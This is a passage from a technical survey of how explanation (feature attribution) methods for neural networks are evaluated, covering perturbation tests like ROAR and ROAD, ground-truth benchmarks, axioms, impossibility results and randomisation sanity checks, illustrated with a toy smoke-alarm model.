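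Conditional replacement would give x1 and x2 zero importance in both formulas, so it cannot show that the second formula ignores x2. Marginal replacement can show this, but it uses an input that training never covered. That is acceptable for someone worried about a broken detector, because a breakdown is the event that would make (0, 1, 1) occur. It is much harder to say what event the test represents for neighbouring pixels in a photograph, because they nearly always resemble each other.

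### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is to make the altered inputs ordinary by training on them. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better attribution method.

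The first test of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. The ranking was deliberately the worst possible, with the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until 75% of the features had been removed and only the useful ones were left to remove.

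The main experiment tested 18 attribution methods on three image collections, removing from 10% to 90% of the features and training the model five times for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than a random ranking and often did worse. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work. Two methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both compute heatmaps for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the heatmaps, while VarGrad takes their variance.

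The main objection to ROAR is that it never scores the model that the explanations describe. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses ROAR in its own experiments, notes that the result reflects the key features of the dataset more than the particular model. Hooker and colleagues accept that the evaluated model is different, but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not fall, either the removed pixels were useless or other pixels carry the same information. Repeating the test with many different shares of pixels removed should reveal the second case, because accuracy will drop suddenly once all the pixels carrying that information are gone.

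This reply fails for the twin detectors. If the original model computes x1 + 0.4·x3, it ignores x2, so the explanation (1, 0, 0.4) is correct and (0, 1, 0.4) is badly wrong. ROAR removes x1 when it tests the first explanation and x2 when it tests the second, and each time the new model learns the same task from the remaining twin. The two accuracies are therefore equal, and they stay equal after every further removal because the remaining features are always equivalent. Testing more removal shares would reveal that the detectors duplicate each other, but not which one the original model used. Silencing one detector in the original model, without retraining, distinguishes the two explanations because the output falls by 1 when x1 is silenced and doesn't change when x2 is.

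So the objection holds wherever features duplicate one another, and the 63.53% accuracy on a tenth of the pixels suggests that photographs contain a lot of duplication. ROAR is suitable for testing which method finds the pixels that carry information about the class across a dataset, but not for checking what one deployed model relies on. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR's results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the explanation, and advises against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone.

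### Hiding the shape of the hole

Retraining has its own flaw, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so the program covers it with a flat patch. The new network can predict the answer from the position of the patch, so accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

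Rong and colleagues tested how much information such patches contain by training a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white maps of the removed pixels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% on the full images.

Their remedy, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), makes the hole hard to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours:

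new value = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

When a missing pixel's neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the exact averages.

With the old way of filling in removed pixels, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods. Their rank correlation under retraining was −0.01, and it rose to 0.61 with the new filling. When the most important pixels were removed first, integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad moved from last to first among four variants, so leakage through the mask can overturn a ROAR result. Retraining also made much less difference with the new filling. The rankings with and without it correlated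 at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

ROAD scores the original model without retraining it, which removes the main objection to ROAR. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD because it takes little compute and produces fewer artificial-looking inputs. But filling in pixels from their neighbours is a form of conditional replacement. Where the neighbours carry the same information, filling in the pixels restores part of what was removed, just as filling in x1 from x2 changes nothing. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) goes further by regenerating the whole input, and uses random deletion of an equal amount of content as a control.

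### Preparing the model for missing features

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, also train on altered inputs, but they choose the alterations without using any explanation. They fine-tune (continue training) a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of features removed, up to a limit β. The masks contain no information about the class, and the same fine-tuned copy can be used to evaluate every explanation method.

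The test then stays within that limit. If an explanation names s of the N features, the program removes a random selection from those s, of size

number removed = the smaller of α·s and β·N

where α is the share it would remove if there were no limit. With 100 patches, an explanation naming 40 of them, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the program removes 10 patches instead of 20. The score is the fall in accuracy, averaged over random selections, and a larger fall is better. A companion score removes features that the explanation did not name, and there a smaller fall is better.

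Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by degrading established explanation methods step by step with random changes, so they knew the right ranking in advance. An ordinary fidelity score was sometimes higher for completely random explanations than for ones that matched the known answer. F-Fidelity recovered the right ranking better than earlier metrics on images, time series and text. The test assumes the starting method was reasonably faithful, since random changes may not make a poor explanation worse.

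The objection to ROAR applies here in a weaker form. If the original model ignores x2, fine-tuning with x1 sometimes missing will push the copy towards using x2, because x2 is the only evidence of smoke when x1 is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem with a stricter requirement that an attribution counts as faithful only if the explained model itself was trained on the altered inputs that the test uses. Developers can plan for this when training a new model, but it doesn't help with an existing one.

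### Changing the score instead of the filling

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that depends less on the replacement. They combined five replacements, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 set-ups, and ranked the same attribution methods under each, using 100 ImageNet photographs. They got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important patches first, and 23 when they removed the least important first.

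One study rated each set-up by removing image patches in random order and recording how long the network kept predicting the original class. The prediction lasted longest when a diffusion model, a type of image generator, filled the gaps. Patches from other training photographs worked badly because, although real, they added evidence that contradicted the rest of the picture. People cannot judge by eye how well a fill will work, because it also depends on how the network was trained. Flat, average-coloured patches worked well for one version of ResNet-50 but badly for the other, which had been trained differently.

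The random curve also limits what each test can detect. If the output collapses under random removal, a good ranking has little room to make it fall faster, though a lot of room to keep it high when the least important patches go first. If the output holds up, the reverse is true. Blücher and colleagues therefore combine the two tests in the symmetric relevance gain:

SRG = average output when the least important go first − average output when the most important go first

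A random ranking scores 0 on average under any replacement. For the alarm, A scores 0.90 − 0.83 = 0.07 and B scores −0.07, because B removes the features in the reverse order. A baseline of 0.5 halves both scores but keeps their signs.

SRG produced seven different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. In the final comparison, Shapley values scored 0.47 when they used the same filling as the test and 0.40 with the least suitable one, so matching the filling helped. Even the lower score beat layer-wise relevance propagation (0.35) and removing one patch at a time (0.33). Picard and colleagues later tested SRG with more attribution methods and baselines, and found that it still depended somewhat on the baseline.

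### Optimising the curves directly

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses a metric, the area under the insertion curve, as a training target to maximise. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank an image's pixels while the explained model stays fixed. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the model's original prediction.

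The evaluation used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four image models. The score was the insertion area minus the deletion area. The insertion test replaced missing pixels with blurred ones, and the deletion test replaced them with zeros. Ra-NEM had the highest average score, 0.494, and came first on three models. On VGG-16 it came fifth, scoring 0.395 compared with 0.532 for RISE, which estimates importance from many randomly masked copies of the image.

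Møller and colleagues also varied the replacement used for scoring on one model, ConvNeXt. The last column below gives their main result for that model:

| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Blur for insertion, zero for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

They conclude that the scores are sensitive to the replacement but the ranking appears stable. This holds in the first three columns, where the score amounts to SRG. In the last column, integrated gradients overtakes RISE, so only Ra-NEM keeps the same rank, first, in every column. The comparison also covers just three methods on one model. The replacement used in training mattered much less. Versions of Ra-NEM trained with only blur, only noise or only zeros scored 0.450, 0.465 and 0.464, against 0.468 for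 the version trained with all three.

A high score on a curve is weak evidence for a method built to maximise that curve. Møller and colleagues therefore also measured how much of an image they had to remove before the predicted class changed. On ResNet-50, this took 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM's ranking and 24.2% with RISE's. This second test also replaces pixels with zeros, so, like the first, it can be affected by inputs that are unfamiliar to the model.

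## Checking explanations against a known answer

Perturbation tests work out what matters to a model from changes in its output. The approach that researchers propose most often is more direct and compares the explanation with a reference answer, usually called the ground truth. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 publications, out of their 362, that proposed some version of it. The reference answer can come from three sources:

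- Human annotations: people mark the part of the input that justifies the answer, such as the outline of a bird.
- Planted features: researchers build or alter the data so that they know which feature carries the information.
- Readable models: researchers explain a model so simple that they can see from its formula what it does. Only 12 publications proposed this.

### Scoring the overlap

For images, the reference answer is usually a mask, meaning the set of pixels in the right region. Suppose a tiny photograph has 16 pixels and a bird fills the four in the middle, shown here in bold. The numbers are a heatmap's attributions:

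| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0 | **5** | **3** | 0 |
| 0 | **2** | **0** | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pointing game checks whether the heatmap's highest-valued pixel lies inside the mask. Here that pixel is the 8 in the corner, which is outside the mask, so the heatmap misses. A method's score is its share of hits over many images.

Intersection over union (IoU) turns the heatmap into a region by keeping the pixels above a threshold. It then divides the number of pixels in both the region and the mask by the number in at least one of them. A threshold of 4 keeps the pixels with values 8 and 5. One of these is on the bird, and the region and the mask together cover five pixels, so the IoU is 1/5 = 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 1 also keeps the 3 and the 2, which raises the IoU to 3/5 = 0.6.

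Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced two scores that need no threshold:

relevance mass accuracy = sum of the attributions inside the mask / sum of all attributions

relevance rank accuracy = share of the K highest pixels that lie inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask

The attributions on the bird add up to 10 and the total is 20, so the mass accuracy is 0.5. The four highest-scoring pixels have attributions of 8, 5, 3 and 2, and three of them are on the bird, so the rank accuracy is 0.75. If the 8 outside the bird were 28, the mass accuracy would fall to 0.25 and the rank accuracy would stay the same.

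Arras and colleagues object to IoU because it rewards heatmaps that cover the whole object, although a model may rely on only part of it. If a model recognises the bird by one pixel of its beak, a heatmap that marks only that pixel has an IoU of 0.25 and a mass accuracy of 1. Rank accuracy partly shares this weakness, because it always counts as many pixels as the object has. The scores should also be compared with chance. A uniform heatmap would have a mass accuracy of 0.25 here, and always pointing at the centre of the image does well in the pointing game because photographers tend to centre their subject.

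### Annotations measure plausibility

If the model recognises birds by the branches they sit on, a truthful heatmap marks the branches and has a mass accuracy of 0. A method that outlines whatever object stands out would score 1 regardless of how the model works. The score measures plausibility, because the mask is based on what people consider a good reason. This matters because models often rely on the background. Arras and colleagues mention image classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, or that find a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape.

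The annotator's view can also affect which explanation of the alarm scores higher, A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) or B = (0, 0, 0.4), even though the alarm works the same way. An annotator who thinks of smoke as the sign of a fire would mark the two smoke detectors, which gives A a mass accuracy of 0.71 and B 0. An annotator who trusts only heat would mark the third sensor, which gives A 0.29 and B 1.

Overlap with annotations therefore depends on both whether the model relies on what people marked and whether the explanation shows what the model relies on. If other evidence shows that the explanation method is faithful, low overlap suggests that the model relies on something people didn't mark. If other evidence shows that the model does rely on the marked object, low overlap suggests that the explanation method is unfaithful. Most evaluations on ordinary photographs establish neither, so a low score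 could come from the model, the method or both.

Plausibility is still worth measuring, since people have to make sense of an explanation before they can use it. But people can easily mistake a gain in plausibility for a gain in fidelity. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SmoothGrad. Its inventors presented it as an improvement because its heatmaps are less noisy, but nobody had shown that a correct heatmap should be smooth.

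### The argument for planted features

Planting the answer avoids the dependence on human opinion. Zhou and colleagues imagine a network that detects cancer in X-ray images from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where the centre stamps the time in a corner of each image. Most of the cancer cases come from the centre, so the network may learn to read the stamp. A researcher can create this situation on purpose and check whether the explanation finds the stamp. The argument for doing so has four steps:

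1. Only the planted feature predicts the label.
2. The model predicts the label accurately.
3. Therefore the model uses the planted feature.
4. Therefore a good explanation points to that feature and to nothing else.

It is hard to ensure that a network relies on the feature treated as the right answer. Even if every cancer image carries a stamp, the network can still use the tumour. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds in which the background matched the animal perfectly, and whose designers had treated the background as the right answer. A network trained on those images was accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together, so a heatmap highlighting the animal could have been correct. Accuracy cannot show which of two matching features a model uses.

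Their remedy is to randomize the labels so that the original images don't help predict them. They keep each image's label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and then add the planted feature to the images whose new label is positive. With two classes, a model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. At r = 0.5, that is 50%, and the chance of guessing at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is below one in 10^40, so a network that accurate must be using the planted feature.

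If r is 0.8, the original image still predicts the label 80% of the time, so a network can use both the image and the planted feature. Zhou and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the classifier's accuracy between the two. For a perfect classifier, the planted feature's share is at least 1.5 − r, or 0.7 here. This is a range of acceptable answers, and it depends on accepting Shapley values as the standard.

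A model can recognise an image without a stamp by its empty corner, so a correct heatmap may mark the place where the stamp would have been. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as relevant every region that any planted change could affect. Their score is the share of total absolute attribution that falls in these regions.

Researchers trained 100 networks to separate similar bird species after planting a blur, a brightness change, a colour shift, noise or a watermark in the images. They kept the 70% that passed 95% accuracy. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best of five methods, with 69% of its attribution in the correct region. That region covered 40% of the image on average, so a random heatmap would have scored about 40%.

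The result for text was worse. Beer reviews were labelled at random, and every article in them was changed to "the" for one label and "a" for the other, so only the articles could predict the label. The network was over 97% accurate, yet only 8.6% of its attention went to the articles, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

### Features that help only by cancelling noise

The final step of the argument assumes that an accurate model ignores every feature that does not predict the label. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a very simple counterexample. Let s be the quantity to predict and d an unrelated disturbance, and let the model receive

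x1 = s + d and x2 = d

The model x1 − x2 recovers s exactly. On its own, x2 carries no information about s, but subtracting it removes the disturbance from x1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model corrects for age. In photographs, lighting can be a suppressor variable.

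With s = 3 and d = 2, the inputs are x1 = 5 and x2 = 2, and the output is x1 − x2 = 3. The Shapley values with a baseline of 0 are 5 and −2. They exactly match the change in output when either input or both are removed, so their infidelity is 0. But if the known answer is x1 alone, the −2 counts as an error, and only 5/7 of the absolute attribution is on the correct input. A fidelity test and a known-answer test can therefore give conflicting results even for a model that is a single subtraction.

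They disagree because they define importance differently. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) distinguish features that influence the model, here x1 and x2, from features statistically related to the target, here only x1. They argue that an explanation should highlight only the latter, because a doctor who sees age or sex highlighted may conclude that it is linked to the disease. When they tested explanation methods on synthetic images with suppressors, most methods could not distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors.

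In this example, "using a feature" can mean two things. If the disturbance itself changes, x1 and x2 change together and the output stays at 3. If someone changes only the recorded value of x2, the output changes. A scientist looking for signs of a disease needs to know that x2 is unrelated to it, whereas an engineer worried about a faulty entry needs to know that the model's output depends on x2. Designers of a benchmark with planted features should state which of these people it is meant to serve.

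This affects the bird experiment as well. A network may detect a brightened region by comparing it with its surroundings. Some of the attribution outside the planted region could then be correct, so 69% may understate how well SHAP did. The problem is smaller for a watermark, which a network can recognise without using the rest of the image.

### Checking separately what the model relies on

The best defence of known-answer tests is to establish the model's reliance by experiment before scoring any explanation. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, did this with a dataset called BAM. They pasted objects of ten kinds, such as dogs and backpacks, into scenes of ten kinds, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, to make 100,000 images. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Yang and Kim then removed each part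 in turn:

| Network | Full image | Object removed | Scene removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Guessing would give 10%, so each network depends on the part it was trained to name and doesn't need the other. An explanation method should therefore give the object more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. Yang and Kim score each method by this difference, so they don't have to specify exactly how important the object is. Grad-CAM and TCAV, a concept-based method, showed the largest differences. Guided backpropagation tended to produce similar heatmaps for both networks.

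In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) checked reliance on smaller parts using 50 species of computer-drawn birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They could redraw any bird without a part such as its beak, and they included birds with missing parts in the training data so that removal would not produce an unfamiliar input. They also removed background objects. In every network but one, at least 99% of these objects had almost no effect, which makes a hidden reliance on the background unlikely.

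To score a feature attribution, they remove each part, record how far the output falls, and compare the order of the falls with the order of the attributions:

score = 1/2 + 1/2 × rank correlation

A score of 0.5 means no correlation. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 0.59 and Grad-CAM 0.55, which correspond to correlations of only 0.18 and 0.10. The highest score among the 24 combinations of network and method was 0.79, a correlation of 0.58. Many methods were much better at identifying which parts mattered than at ranking them.

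This reference answer comes from removing one part at a time, the same procedure B uses. For the alarm it would be (0, 0, 0.4), so B would score 1 and A would score 0. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. They handle redundancy better in another test, where they list every set of parts sufficient to identify the species and compare the explanation with the best-matching set.

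CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, uses questions about computer-drawn scenes with three to ten objects. A typical one is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the mask covers that sphere. A network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and the explanations of its correct answers scored as follows:

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
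| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The evidence that the network relies on the object is weaker here. Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object. The best methods scored about the same on these as on all questions, so they concluded that the network always looks at the object. But this inference depends on the heatmaps that the benchmark is supposed to test. Recolouring or removing the object would have been an independent check. They also concede that the network might use an object's shadow, which lies outside the mask, to judge its shape.

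The scores are also optimistic, because Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the same questions they used to compare the methods. With a black baseline, integrated gradients would have scored 0.27 instead of 0.71. For complex questions, such as those comparing several objects, they could not identify a single correct mask, so they made several. Among the masks that depend on the question, layer-wise relevance propagation had a mass accuracy of 0.82 on the narrowest and 0.91 on the broadest.

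### Models simple enough to read

Reading a model directly shows exactly what it computes, but the right attribution can still be unclear. The alarm's formula, max(x1, x2) + 0.4·x3, contains all three sensors. If the reference answer is the set of features in the formula, A names all three and B names only one. If it is the effect of each sensor failing alone, B is exactly right. The correct attribution is undisputed mainly for features the model does not contain. An explanation that credits a fourth, unconnected sensor is wrong under either reference answer. Linear models can have the same problem. In x1 − x2, the weights 1 and −1 suggest two equally important features to a reader who does not know that x2 only cancels noise.

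Simple models and artificial data are also very different from the systems people want to explain. *AttributionLab* (2023) defends its fully synthetic setting as a laboratory test for methods before deployment, but concedes that it may look primitive compared with real data and networks. Yang and Kim argue that if a method fails an easy test, it will probably fail harder ones, though passing does not guarantee that it will work elsewhere.

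A method that fails on one benchmark can still do well on another. Grad-CAM ranked near the top on BAM but last on CLEVR-XAI. Its coarse heatmaps probably suit large objects better, since its rank accuracy on CLEVR-XAI rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the target was large. Its results also varied with the model, averaging 0.86 across all the FunnyBirds tests with VGG-16 but 0.69 with ResNet-50.

A benchmark result therefore doesn't reliably show how well an explanation method will work on a different network and task. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers instead train models that are certain to use a known feature and check that the method finds it. The planted feature should be about as faint as the flaws that worry the developers, because SHAP found conspicuous watermarks more reliably than faint ones.

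## Formal axioms and randomisation tests

Developers rarely know the correct explanation for a model in use, but they can check conditions that any correct explanation should meet. Some of these conditions are axioms, which are rules about the attributions, such as what they must add up to. Randomisation tests check whether scrambling the model changes the explanation. Some classification schemes separate axioms from randomisation tests, while Dembinsky and colleagues classify the randomisation test under fidelity.

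### Four common axioms

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.
- Zero attribution for unused features, also called the dummy axiom: a feature that never affects the output gets 0.
- Symmetry: two features with interchangeable roles and the same values get equal attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their programmers wrote them.

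*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced integrated gradients, used completeness and implementation invariance to justify the method.

For the alarm, completeness requires the attributions to add up to the full output of 1.4. Explanation A = (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) passes, but explanation B = (0, 0, 0.4) fails because it adds up to only 0.4. Both explanations satisfy the other three axioms because they give the smoke detectors equal attributions, would give 0 to a fourth, unconnected sensor, and depend only on the model's outputs.

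A method that multiplies each gradient by its input can break implementation invariance when two inputs are equal. The function max(x1, x2) can be written as x1 + max(x2 − x1, 0) or as x2 + max(x1 − x2, 0). When x1 = x2, the inner maximum is at a corner, where it has no single slope, and deep-learning software usually sets the slope there to 0. The method then returns (1, 0, 0.4) for one version of the alarm and (0, 1, 0.4) for the other. Both add up to 1.4, so a completeness check would miss the problem. Exact ties are rare, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation break the axiom more generally, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. Their rules pass credit back through the layers, so the result can depend on how the network is built.

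### Turning a rule into a score

An axiom gives a yes or a no, but a program can also measure how badly an explanation breaks it. For completeness, the natural score is

completeness gap = | sum of the attributions − (f(x) − f(baseline)) |

A's gap is 0 and B's is 1.0, which is 71% of the output to be explained. For the alarm, squaring this gap gives the infidelity for removing every sensor at once.

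The other axioms allow similar scores, such as the total attribution given to unused features or the difference between two attributions that should be equal. One metric that Dembinsky and colleagues describe shifts all the inputs and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The outputs stay the same, so any change in the explanation counts as an error. Honegger's *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) used a set of axioms to compare LIME and SHAP on house prices and machine failures.

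Such scores are useful even for methods proven to satisfy an axiom, because software usually only approximates them. Programs replace the integral in integrated gradients with a sum, and usually estimate Shapley values from a sample of feature groups. The completeness gap then measures the numerical error. Unused features are harder to test, because changing a feature many times can show that a model uses it but cannot prove that it never does.

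A small completeness gap doesn't show that the credit went to the right features. Multiplying B by 3.5 gives (0, 0, 1.4), which closes the gap by crediting the heat sensor with the entire output.

### What the axioms guarantee

The explanation (0, 0, 1.4) satisfies all four axioms, but a fifth, linearity, rules it out. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains linearity with models that combine the votes of several others in a weighted sum. The attributions for the combined model should be the sum of the attributions for its parts, with the same weights. The alarm is the sum of a smoke part, max(x1, x2), and a heat part, 0.4·x3. The smoke part doesn't use x3, so x3 gets 0, and completeness and symmetry give 0.5 each to x1 and x2. In the heat part, x3 gets the whole 0.4. Adding the parts gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), so A is the only explanation of the alarm that satisfies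 all five axioms.

For other models, several attributions can satisfy the axioms. For f = x1²·x2 at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3. Both methods satisfy the five axioms, and symmetry rules out neither result because x1 and x2 aren't interchangeable in f.

Attributions can also satisfy the axioms without answering the user's question. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs functions for which Shapley values give more credit to irrelevant features than to relevant ones. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of features that determines the prediction.

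Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about what a user can infer from complete and linear attributions, such as those of SHAP and integrated gradients. Suppose an applicant wants to know whether raising one feature will raise the model's output. Consider two models with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

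- One model's output rises steadily, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and keeps rising.
- The other's climbs to 1.5 halfway, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling.

Completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. Raising the feature to 1.1 increases the output to 1.1 in one model and lowers it to 0.9 in the other, so the applicant can't use the attribution to decide what to do.

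The theorem extends this example to any two behaviours near the input that a user might want to tell apart. Suppose the user decides between "rising" and "falling" from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the probability of a correct decision on the least favourable rising model, and sensitivity the same for falling models. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The proof works because, for any behaviour near the input and any number, some model has that behaviour and receives that number as its attribution. The model only has to vary in the right way between the input and the baseline.

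The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and the usual methods give the right answer for linear models.

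The theorem concerns the worst case, and attribution methods may do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to infer whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a simple family of one-feature curves, the sign of a complete and linear attribution contradicts the slope at least a quarter of the time.

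A better reply is that these attributions measure something other than the effect of small changes. In both one-feature models, the attribution of 1 is exactly the effect of replacing the feature with its baseline. The alarm's sensors are either on or off, so they can't change slightly, and the theorem doesn't apply. It does apply when a loan applicant wants to know what a slightly higher income would do. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many changed inputs. Checking whether a model responds to any of ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs under their assumptions, which include a limit on how steeply the output can change.

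The theorem is about what people can conclude from attribution results. Sarpong and Commey instead describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP and integrated gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove that some requirements conflict, and the proof has been checked by computer in Lean. If the two smoke detectors always agree, the models x1 + 0.4·x3 and x2 + 0.4·x3 predict equally well. A faithful ranking puts x1 above x2 for the first model and below it for the second. A ranking that stays the same across equally good models can't do both, so it has to tie them.

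### Randomising the model

Some heatmaps look convincing although they contain almost no information about the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using the model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to this output. The paper proposed two tests to identify such uninformative explanations.

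The parameter randomisation test replaces what the network has learned with random numbers:

1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, the one nearest the output, with random values, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original. A method that depends on the weights should show a large drop.

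A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others as they were.

The data randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images. If its heatmaps resemble those of a network trained on the true labels, they can't be explaining how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that stays the same as before can't have been explaining the diagnosis.

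They measured similarity in four ways. Two are rank correlations between the pixels' attributions, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average, spread and pattern of pixel values in small patches. The fourth correlates histograms of gradients, which record the direction of edges in each heatmap.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed the parameter test because its heatmaps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Combining it with Grad-CAM also failed this test. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's heatmaps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of each handwritten digit.

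For integrated gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. After several rounds of randomisation, a bird was still visible in the heatmap and the rank correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but with signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input's difference from the baseline, so the outline of the bird remains visible even when the gradients are random.

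The alarm shows how much the treatment of signs can matter. Its formula has two weights, 1 for the smoke part and 0.4 for the heat sensor. Suppose randomisation changes them to 0.2 and −0.7:

| Explanation | Original | After randomisation | Rank correlation with signs | Rank correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.5, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1, −0.7) | +1 | −1 |
| B | (0, 0, 0.4) | (0, 0, −0.7) | −1 | +1 |

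A low correlation counts as a pass, so B passes and A fails when signs are kept, and the results reverse when absolute values are used. A real test would average over many random draws, but with absolute values B would score +1 in nearly all of them. Because the smoke detectors are redundant, B gives both of them 0 whatever the weights are. B fails the absolute-value test because it correctly reports this redundancy, which randomisation doesn't change.

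### Objections to the tests

The choice of task can also make heatmaps look insensitive to the model. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to the same pixels as a trained one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different pixels. In one task, each image pairs an object from a relevant group, such as an espresso, with an object from an irrelevant group, such as a baboon, and the network has to name the relevant object. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's heatmaps highlighted the espresso, while the random network's covered both halves of the image. Plain gradients showed the same difference, so both methods passed the test.

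This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but not the finding that the method can be insensitive on ordinary tasks. The evidence is mainly example heatmaps, which readers have to compare by eye. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods.

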